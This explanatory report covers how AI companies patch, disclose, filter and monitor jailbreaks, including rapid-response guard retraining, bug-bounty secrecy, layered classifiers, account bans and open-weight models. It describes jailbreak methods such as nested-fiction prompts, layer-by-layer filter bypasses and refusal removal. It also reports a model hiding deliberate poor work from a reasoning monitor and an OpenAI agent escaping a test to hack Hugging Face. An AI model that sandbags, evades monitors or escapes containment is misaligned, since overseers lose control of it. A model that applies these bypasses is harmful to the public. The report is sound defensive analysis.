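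Slow responses to jailbreak reports can have consequences beyond the jailbreak. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 after Anthropic did not immediately fix a reported jailbreak, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

### Rapid response: from one example to a thousand

Suppose the company accepts the report and has one working prompt. An attacker can reword that prompt, so the company needs a defence against versions it hasn't seen.

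*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to build a patch from very few examples. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, had largely given up on making a model that resists every attack. People had publicly broken strong new defences within hours of their release. The researchers instead asked how well a company could do if it noticed each new jailbreak and reacted quickly.

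Their method started with one successful jailbreak. A language model summarised the strategy behind it, then wrote a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. The researchers repeated this step, which they called proliferation, until they had 1,000 variants of each strategy, spread across many kinds of harm. They then mixed the variants with harmless requests from real conversations. They used this mixture to retrain a guard model, a small safety classifier that reads each request before the main model does, and left the main model unchanged.

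To test the method, they tried six published jailbreak strategies on three models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each strategy had a familiar version, which supplied the retraining examples, and an unfamiliar version, which simulated an attacker's attempt to get round the patch. For a strategy that hides requests in code, for instance, the familiar version used two common encodings and the unfamiliar version used a third. The harmful requests in the tests differed from those in the training examples.

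After retraining on a single example of each strategy, the guard cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) on familiar versions and 93.6% (a factor of more than 15) on unfamiliar ones. A strategy that worked on half of all requests before the patch would now work about once in 480 tries in its familiar version and about once in 30 in an unfamiliar one. Thirty tries is not many for a determined attacker, but on a hosted model each failure is logged and may lead the vendor to close the attacker's account.

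The researchers compared the retrained guard with four other defences built from the same variants. One was a set of text-matching rules that a language model wrote and refined. With one example per strategy, the rules also cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on unfamiliar versions, because a defence that recognises wording is easier to evade by rewording. The other three defences trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts, showed the guard the most similar known jailbreaks each time it made a decision, or added protective text to the user's message. All of them helped, but none matched the retrained guard.

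The number of variants greatly affected the result. Using a more capable model to write them had less consistent effects across the five defences, though it helped the retrained guard.

#### The cost in wrongly blocked requests

A guard model scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests, so companies are careful about doing it. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attempts to use a new jailbreak. A patch that stops all 1,000 but also blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests would turn away about 10,000 harmless requests a day.

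Peng and colleagues set the retrained guard's threshold so that it would refuse harmless requests about as often as the original system did. All five defences refused somewhat more harmless requests than before, and the retrained guard added the fewest. So it had become better at telling jailbreaks from ordinary requests, rather than just refusing more of everything. However, the harmless requests used in training and testing came from the same collection of conversations. The guard may have learned to recognise that collection, and it could refuse more harmless requests from a different group of users.

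#### What the experiment leaves open

The reductions are impressive for so little data, but the researchers chose the unfamiliar versions themselves, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting a prompt until it worked. The experiment also assumed that the company could detect a successful jailbreak by reviewing answers it had already sent. If the company misses the jailbreak, it has no example from which to generate similar ones.

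In Clymer and colleagues' later safety case, a hypothetical developer adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data of both its classifiers and its main model. Timm and colleagues suggest that a company could start even earlier by automatically combining the techniques in their collection and training against the results before anyone uses them. They argue that weaknesses that automated searches can find with few resources should also be easy to patch. The resistance of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their test gives this some support, but a company that trained on this collection could still be vulnerable to techniques outside it.

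### Why the time to patch matters

Once the guard passes its tests, a company that hosts its model can turn the guard on for all users at once. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its models every 24 hours. The paper's simple mathematical model of how safeguards reduce risk helps show how much the speed of patching matters.

The expected harm per year with a given AI system $A$ available is

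$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt.$$

Here $a$ is the number of people who attempt the harm each year, and $D$ is the average damage when one of them succeeds. $f_T(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and $p_A(t)$ is the chance that someone who spends time $t$ will succeed. The risk that the assistant adds is $R$ with the safeguarded assistant minus $R$ without any assistant.

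Safeguards enter the model as lost time. If an attacker can use $Q$ answers a day, then getting $r$ answers from an unprotected model takes $r/Q$ days. With safeguards, the attacker also spends $E(r)$ on getting round them, so

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Some people will have given up by then.

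Patching matters because it changes how $E(r)$ grows. Without patches, an attacker pays once for a universal jailbreak and can use it for every later request. With patches, the attacker has to keep paying. Suppose someone needs 90 answers and can use three a day, because each has to be tried out before the next question makes sense. The project takes 30 days. Finding a new jailbreak takes seven hours, and rewording an old one takes ten minutes. (These numbers are invented, apart from the three answers a day, which is an assumption in the safety case.)

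| Company's response | Jailbreaks needed in 30 days | Time spent on them |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 7 hours |
| Effective patch after a week | 5 | 35 hours |
| Effective patch after 24 hours | 30 | 210 hours |
| Patch after 24 hours that blocks only the exact prompt | 1, plus 29 rewordings | About 12 hours |

At seven hours of work a day, the daily patch adds 30 days to the project, doubling its length. The same daily schedule adds less than two days if each patch covers only the exact wording. In this example, a slow patch that stops the underlying technique delays the project more than a fast one that doesn't.

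The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of three answers a day. An attacker who could ask all 90 questions in one afternoon would need only one jailbreak, and a patch the next morning would come too late. The assumption seems reasonable for a long laboratory project, where each problem appears only after the previous step, but it is harder to defend for an attack that needs one working piece of code.

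#### When a universal jailbreak appears suddenly

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a much worse case, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the developer can't patch it. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because amateurs need a long time to turn answers into a weapon. The developer allows itself one month to repair its safeguards or, if that fails, to restrict access to the model, which leaves a margin of two months.

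The researchers acknowledge that this margin depends on uncertain inputs. They also assume that the release of a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt the harm, although a widely publicised one could attract people who would never have tried. They concede that the argument fails for harms that take only days, since a month's delay would be far too long, and they leave that case as an open problem.

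In the simulation, the company's last resort is to cut off access, which it can do only while it controls the model. The simulation also compares a world with the assistant to a world without any assistant, so it doesn't by itself show what happens when a blocked attacker can use the same jailbreak on another company's model.

### Whether fixes last

Researchers can judge whether patches work over time by attacking successive versions of a model in the same way. Timm and colleagues did this with xAI's Grok. Of the jailbreaks their experienced tester assembled, 10 were universal for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. For chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. It also had more overall when the researchers combined techniques at random.

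The researchers did not establish what xAI had changed. But if the company had trained Grok to resist the jailbreak techniques themselves, the improvement should have appeared in several domains, since the techniques were the same in each. More likely, xAI strengthened its defences against biological requests in particular, perhaps with a filter for that subject. Such a change would still be worthwhile, because biological weapons are among the worst possible misuses, but it would leave the same techniques available for requests on other subjects.

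The results for Anthropic's models are more encouraging. The bug-bounty firm 0DIN counted 130, then 91, then 11 working bypasses against three successive releases. Each release stopped more of the techniques that had worked on the one before. The last count comes from the model's first day, so it probably understates how many bypasses people would find over the model's lifetime. When Anthropic released that model, it said it suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance.

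Individual jailbreaks can still last for months. In an earlier test reported by Futurism, researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that a technique more than seven months old still worked on many of the leading chatbots of the time.

In July 2026 a security researcher, working with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, described seven ways to jailbreak language models, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article that cites an account in IEEE Spectrum. The jailbreaks produced instructions for petrol bombs and methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium for weapons. Two worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher retried one of the two, called Inception, and the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic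 did not answer emails about it.

If the account is accurate, this is a failure of the simplest kind of patch. The researcher argues that even a basic blocklist would have caught the unchanged prompts. Anthropic may never have fixed the jailbreak, or it may have lost the fix when it updated its models or filters. It may also have closed the report because it considered the answers harmless, which would be easier to defend for petrol bombs than for uranium enrichment. The account comes from one side of a dispute, so it is fairly weak evidence about which of these happened. It does suggest that outsiders cannot treat "resolved" as proof that a jailbreak has stopped working.

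In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described a jailbreak, also called Inception by its finder, that sets one fictional scenario inside another. The center, part of the same institute at Carnegie Mellon, had told Anthropic about it on 6 March that year. If the two jailbreaks are the same technique, as seems likely, Anthropic had known of it for more than a year and a half when the researcher tried it again.

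### Why one company's report concerns the others

Inception also shows why reporting a jailbreak to a single company is often not enough. Nearly the same wording got past the safeguards of eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. A second jailbreak in the same note worked on seven of them. If the finder had reported Inception only to OpenAI, even a perfect fix there would have left the other seven services exposed without their owners knowing.

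The CERT Coordination Center has dealt with this problem in ordinary software since 1988. It takes a report from whoever found a flaw, privately warns all affected companies, gives them time to work on a fix, and then publishes the flaw. For the Inception jailbreak, it notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. The first five had 50 days' warning, and X had 17.

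According to the note's summary, various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But of the seven companies with individual entries, only DeepSeek had supplied a statement, and the center had no power to make the others answer. DeepSeek called the technique a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its model's protections.

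For DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, which also publish model weights, the warning could help only with their own services and future models.

### Secrecy before and after a fix

Bug-bounty agreements can prevent this kind of warning. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose findings, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's terms are equally broad: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." It is legally unclear whether someone who signed such an agreement may tell another company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows this, and allows publication once the researcher and the company agree on timing.

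There is a good case for some secrecy. If a researcher posts a powerful jailbreak before the company has fixed it, anyone can use it to collect dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy without an end date. Under earlier practice in software security, someone who found a flaw could publish it after giving the company a few months to fix it, and could still warn others who were affected in the meantime.

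Requiring permanent secrecy may also discourage the people companies most need to hear from. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug-bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some people who find jailbreaks publish them on social media instead, and others might sell them. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher may prefer the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak.

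Software companies can agree to a disclosure deadline because most users will have installed the fix by then, but a downloaded copy of an open-weight model may never get the fix. Publishing the full prompt after 90 or even 900 days can still help someone attack old copies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work only at a high level. This helps more against people who copy and paste prompts than against people who can rebuild one from a description of the idea behind it.

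Publishing a jailbreak does less extra harm when the technique is already well known, or when attackers with the weights can remove a model's refusals anyway. It does the most extra harm when the jailbreak is new, simple and universal, and also works on a capable open-weight model. In that case, there is a reasonable argument for withholding the details indefinitely while still telling every developer.

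### Google's objection

Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe, but get no acknowledgement and cannot track what happens next. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither has a place to explain the method behind a jailbreak, which a company would need to know to defend against variants.

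The two authors also reject Google's premise, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The results of Peng and colleagues support them on this point. A company can quickly make a known technique less effective without solving the general problem. Google's view is more plausible for lasting fixes, because new combinations keep appearing and old jailbreaks sometimes come back. But detailed reports would also help long-term work, so the difficulty of a complete fix is a weak reason not to collect them.

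### Sharing reports and fixes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes immediately. Confidentiality agreements should expire in part once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, and should allow disclosure to governments and other affected developers. Companies should publish their criteria for grading severity, ideally with the option to appeal to an independent expert. Reporting should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, whereas some current programmes run for a month or two and cover one narrow type of attack. Companies should also regularly exchange data on jailbreaks and defences.

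The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether or how quickly a jailbreak reported to one member reaches the others.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports from verified researchers, grade them by a common standard and warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period of secrecy, it would help the researchers publish their findings and pay them from a fund supported by the companies. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. These figures would have made the December complaint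 about Anthropic much easier to assess.

The clearinghouse could also store shared training data for classifiers. This would suit rapid response, because a single example can be enough to generate a large set of variants. Each company could retrain its own guard on the same set instead of starting from nothing to patch a transferable jailbreak. However, the store would be a valuable target for theft, since it would hold thousands of working jailbreaks and information on which models they affect.

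Researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other American universities took a first step in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into the CERT Coordination Center's process. The tool is at an early stage and, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, depends on AI companies choosing to take part. The center's experience with Inception shows how much their participation matters. It reached seven companies within about a month, but published seven weeks after its first notices with a statement from only one of them.

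## What filters, monitoring and account bans add

Filters can stop a jailbreak that nobody has reported. OpenAI tested this before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks. The jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking turned off, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. It completed 10.0% with blocking turned on.

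The jailbreak worked almost perfectly on the model without the filters, but the filters blocked nearly nine-tenths of its successes before OpenAI had made any fix for it. OpenAI then made further changes that reduced the success rate to 0%. Because OpenAI already knew about this jailbreak when it made those changes, the 0% result is weak evidence about other jailbreaks.

### Why a prompt that works on a bare model can fail

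A downloaded model has no classifiers around it, so an attacker who practises on one can't learn what would trigger them. On a hosted service, the attacker's prompt has to look harmless to one classifier but remain clear to the model. The answer then has to get past another classifier and still be useful. Disguising the request more heavily may help with the classifiers but confuse the model.

On GPT-5.6 Sol, a fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking, biology or chemistry and passes them to a slower model, which reasons about whether to block the answer. Other classifiers read Sol's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has finished.

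Companies can also screen the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Timm and colleagues point out that this reasoning may reveal harmful content even when the answer is encoded. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, said it is hard to stop jailbroken models from mentioning the harmful thing they are about to do. If a company could have only one layer of defence, Gleave would make the model reason first and have a monitor read the whole conversation.

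Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be becoming less effective. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that the model controls the content of its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. In one test, OpenAI told both models to deliberately answer questions badly and hide this from a monitor reading their reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The test measured whether models could hide their own poor work, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. But if a jailbreak could also keep incriminating content out of the reasoning, the company would lose one of its better signals of misuse.

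Gleave thinks that attacks developed with full access to open-weight models now transfer less well to hosted ones because companies' training methods have diverged. When a prompt fails on a hosted service, a filter may have blocked it or the model's training may have made it ineffective, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

### How layers multiply

Suppose a jailbreak gets past a request classifier 20% of the time, past the model's refusals 80% of the time, and past an answer classifier 20% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that it gets past all three is

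$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.032.$$

The jailbreak would work four times in five on the bare model, but it works about once in 31 tries on the hosted service. An attacker who can make 20 independent tries still has a 48% chance of at least one success, which is one reason to limit how often people can try.

In practice, layers of defense often fail on the same prompts. Suppose 20 of every 100 versions of the jailbreak are in a little-known language, and both classifiers miss those 20 but catch the other 80. The second classifier then adds nothing to the first. If the model answers 16 of the 20, the success rate is 16%, instead of the 3.2% expected if the classifiers failed independently.

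OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5.6 filters show how large this effect can be. The company ran the filters on deliberately difficult examples and measured the share flagged from the request, from the answer, and overall. The overall share is higher than either of the others, so it presumably includes every example that at least one check caught. The last column of the table gives what the overall share would be if the two checks failed independently.

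| Domain | Flagged from the request | Flagged from the answer | Flagged overall | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In both domains, the filters missed about four times as many examples as two independent checks would have. For cybersecurity, checking both the request and the answer caught less than one percentage point more than checking the answer alone. This is partly because OpenAI included borderline cases, which are hard to classify from either the request or the answer. The filters would probably do better on typical harmful requests, but skilled attackers don't send those.

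A company can try to make its safeguards fail on different prompts. OpenAI trains its models' refusals for biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. Gleave warns that classifiers based on activations may undermine this, because they depend on the same internal numbers as the model's refusals. A jailbreak that makes a harmful request look harmless inside the model could get past both.

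### Attacks designed for layered defences

An attacker can also work on the layers separately. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a small imitation of a hosted service from open-weight models. The main model was Qwen3-14B, and smaller models screened the requests and answers. They first tried a published method that rewrites requests to be more persuasive. Against the best filters, it failed on every request in a set about catastrophic misuse, even with 40 tries at each.

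They then developed a bypass for each layer in turn and combined them. This staged attack succeeded less often than the persuasive rewriting on the unprotected model, but it worked on 71% of the same requests with the filters in place. The attacker needed to know only which layer had blocked each attempt. A company can make this harder by returning the same refusal whichever layer blocks the request, though response times might still reveal the layer.

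In a separate experiment, the researchers developed an attack entirely on a substitute pipeline they had full access to. When they used it on the target without practising there first, it succeeded on 33% of requests. So attacks can transfer even to filters if the attacker practises on something similar. The two experiments used different search methods, so the drop from 71% to 33% doesn't cleanly measure how much the attacker lost by practising elsewhere.

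McKenzie and colleagues set the filters to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could accept, which favoured the defence. But the setup also favoured the attacker, because the filters were small models and the attacker wasn't banned even after a hundred suspicious prompts. The results are good evidence that layered defences are not enough on their own, but the percentages probably don't apply to a company with stronger filters and active monitoring.

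### The AI Security Leaderboard

Most attackers are unlikely to build a staged attack, so the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues is a better guide to what someone could do with public techniques and a modest budget. The researchers used 67 techniques: 23 ways of embedding a harmful request in a prompt, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations such as encodings, and 6 follow-up messages. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and the experienced tester assembled the other 500.

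Testing every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in each threat area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests in that area. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the area, and counted it as universal if it succeeded on at least 75%. An answer counted as a success only if it was helpful, relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list prepared for that request. The early stages should have excluded few strong jailbreaks, since a combination that works on 75% of requests would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

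| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 (estimated) |

The expert was much more efficient than random search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. But both searches had their highest and lowest success rates on the same models and in the same areas, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than found new ones.

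#### What the costs mean

The figures of $58 and $278 are the researchers' spending on the models divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out the attacker's time. They also depend on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. A second calculation in the full report, which discounts jailbreaks that are minor variants of each other, gives $206. Grok is the cheapest model to break by either method, and almost anyone could afford either sum.

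The $14,200 is a different kind of number, because nobody found a jailbreak to put a price on. If 0.3% of random combinations were universal on a model, the chance of drawing 1,000 and finding none would be

$$(1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

So the researchers can be about 95% confident that the true share is lower than that, and that a random search would have to test hundreds of combinations on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of each test gives a lower bound on the cost of the search. The true cost could be slightly higher or a thousand times higher, and the search might never succeed.

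This floor depends on how much testing the researchers did, so it doesn't measure how strong Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is. They report the same floor for biological threats on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they also found no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold is correct for Grok, but the floor is only about 50 times the cost for Gemini.

The same set of combinations produced universal jailbreaks for chemical, radiological and explosive threats on both models, which again suggests that the companies had defended biology in particular. Gleave said biology is ahead because companies started there, partly due to their voluntary commitments, and because it is easier to draw a line around dangerous biology. With chemical weapons, the names are in international treaties, and the sensitive part, manufacturing, overlaps a great deal with ordinary industry.

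#### What the test left out

The leaderboard's most important limitation is that it excludes attacks that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues left these out because of the cost, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. In some older experiments, jailbreaking made a model worse at its task, by as much as 92% in one case Gleave mentioned. But in more recent work, Anthropic found that this effect almost disappears in newer leading models. OpenAI's CyberGym result fits the newer finding, since the jailbroken model lost less than one percentage point. Counting on jailbroken answers to be wrong would therefore be unwise.

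### What expert attackers can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does try adaptive attacks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the expert effort needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. This is the same increase that Davies, who leads the institute's red team, had described. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement in resistance to new attacks, because the red team broke the first model with a public jailbreak it already knew. Times also vary by company, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours for models current in late 2025.

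The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because of a problem with how OpenAI had configured it.

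Timm and colleagues later ran all their combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference, but the model may also resist recycled techniques much better than it resists an expert who adapts.

The evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol is similar. AISI tested it in several rounds before release, and OpenAI improved the safeguards between rounds. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks, apparently without any loss of ability. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. OpenAI published these findings on 9 July. FAR.AI tried its fixed combinations on Sol a few days later, and all of them failed.

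OpenAI gave the institute advantages that a criminal would not have. The institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models. His estimate and the institute's are compatible if inside access and years of practice reduce the time needed from weeks to hours, but nobody has published a direct comparison.

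Experts' jailbreaking work can also be automated. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If methods like this became widely available, the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak would matter less than the number of queries a company lets one person make.

OpenAI has since strengthened the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so fewer of these jailbreaks would reach the outer layers. The tests are OpenAI's own, and their results can't be converted into expert hours.

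### Monitoring people as well as prompts

Monitoring may catch someone whose jailbreak got past the filters, because it covers many conversations. If a company learns of a jailbreak later, it can search its logs for other people who used it.

Monitoring is most useful when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose it notices 5% of the harmful answers that a jailbreak obtains. Someone who needs only one answer has a 95% chance of escaping notice. For the 90-answer project in the previous section, the chance of escaping notice every time is

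$$0.95^{90} \approx 0.01,$$

if each answer carries a separate risk. In practice the same disguise may hide all 90, and the chance of escape could be much higher. Even so, a monitor with a poor detection rate can be a serious problem for a long project.

OpenAI relies on this difference. It expects someone trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated help with problems specific to their work, so it worries less about a single answer getting through. It expects serious help with cyberattacks to take dozens to hundreds of turns. As with the timing of patches, the argument is weaker for an attacker who needs only one missing piece.

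Once an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand. It can then monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or close the account. GPT-6 Astra also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. This lets the company be stricter with suspicious users than with everyone else, though innocent users who are flagged may not know why the model has become less helpful.

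Individual users are harder to monitor and ban when they reach a model through a business. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send requests from thousands of people through one account. It can attach an identifier to each person's requests so that OpenAI can act against one user instead of the whole business, but this is optional. Without identifiers, OpenAI would find it hard to tell one person making 90 related requests from 90 people making one each.

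#### How well bans work

Bans are easy to evade if new accounts are cheap. Anthropic doesn't allow people in China to open accounts, but resellers provide them. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that "everyone I know in China has a Claude account". These customers are mostly ordinary users getting round a regional rule, but a banned attacker could use the same resellers.

Companies could check identities, but many legitimate users would object. Gleave suggests a minimum deposit instead. An attacker who loses 20 accounts during a project would spend $100 if each account costs $5, but $10,000 if each requires a $500 deposit that the company keeps when it bans the user. An honest customer loses nothing, since the deposit pays for ordinary use. However, requiring $500 in advance would exclude many students and people in poorer countries, and it would do little to stop a government or a well-funded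 criminal group.

A ban also delays the attacker and may destroy useful conversation history. These obstacles are modest for a professional but may stop an impulsive amateur. A banned person could still move to an open-weight model.

### What companies catch, and what they miss

Companies have caught serious misuse. Google detected and disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which AI carried out much of the hacking. In both cases the attackers had already obtained useful help, so monitoring limited the damage after other safeguards had failed or had not applied.

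Companies' reports of misuse they have caught are good evidence that monitoring sometimes works. They can't show how often it works, because a company can report only the misuse it noticed. If it bans 100 dangerous users, there may have been 110, or 10,000. A rise from 100 bans to 200 the next year could mean that misuse doubled, or that the company caught twice as large a share of it. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons to prefer the ones where they acted quickly.

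Outsiders sometimes find misuse that companies have not reported. Researchers at Cambridge found that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells trained each other in jailbreaking. The companies might have closed some of the accounts without saying so, so this doesn't prove that they missed the misuse. But the cells presumably taught jailbreaking because it worked often enough to be useful.

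Monitoring can also fail during a developer's own internal tests. When an OpenAI agent escaped from one and hacked Hugging Face, the site's staff noticed before OpenAI did. No customer was misusing the model, and OpenAI had removed its cyber safeguards for the test, so the case is limited evidence of how well the company monitors its public service. But it shows that access to all the logs isn't enough if no person or program checks them in time.

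A company could estimate its miss rate by paying testers to misuse the service from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team. If monitoring caught 30 of 100 testers, then 100 bans would suggest over 300 real attackers, provided that the testers behaved like real attackers. The published recall rates for OpenAI's filters give similar information about single conversations, but a rate for whole accounts would be more useful for judging how much bans achieve.

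### The cost to legitimate users

Stronger filters inevitably block some harmless work. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that this inconveniences ordinary users. When the filters block a request in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user can retry it on a less capable model.

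Anthropic has done something similar with Claude Fable 5. When Gleave once asked it how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and switched to the weaker Claude Opus. The switch is a minor nuisance for most people, since any model can explain fermentation. It matters more to a scientist whose legitimate question only the best model can answer.

A company can block a wide range of biology questions around the dangerous topics because relatively few customers need them answered. Gleave thinks this would not work for cybersecurity. Writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's software inside an operating system, is similar to writing a printer driver, and companies earn much of their revenue from coding. This may partly explain why OpenAI's filters caught fewer of the difficult cyber examples than of the biological ones.

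Stricter filters can let a company make the model itself less cautious. In OpenAI's tests, which excluded the filters, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Its safety score on the most severe requests was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.8%. Users benefit from this trade-off, but it makes the service a little more dependent on safeguards outside the model.

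Vetted access is another way to limit how much safeguards hinder legitimate work. OpenAI gives approved organisations more help with sensitive biology, and approved security workers more help with tasks such as analysing malicious software. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for defenders, one to general models with adjusted safeguards and one to models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI still monitors vetted users, and it requires individual members to turn on extra account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models. This requirement is sensible because an attacker with a stolen account would not need to find a jailbreak.

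Vetting takes time, however, and defenders don't always know in advance what they will need. When OpenAI investigated the attack on Hugging Face, hosted models refused to help with the analysis because it looked too much like hacking. According to Gleave, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model instead.

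## Why open-weight models cannot be patched, and what developers can do instead

Patches, filters, logs and bans all depend on users' requests passing through the developer's servers. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without using those servers.

Makers of ordinary software regularly patch programs that run on other people's machines, and users want those patches because a flaw in their web browser exposes them to criminals. With a jailbreak, the person running the model may benefit from the flaw. A business might install a safer version to protect its customers, but an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

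Without logs, developers also have a harder time improving the next version. Rapid response starts from an example of a successful jailbreak, and a developer never sees the examples that attackers produce on their own machines, so it has to rely on outside researchers and public posts.

### Removing the refusals

Someone with the weights can change the model so that it stops refusing, which removes the need for a jailbreak. They can fine-tune it on examples of harmful requests and helpful answers, or use abliteration, which suppresses the internal "refusal direction" that Ball and colleagues studied. Neither method requires a prompt developed on another model, so transfer is convenient for an attacker with the weights but seldom necessary.

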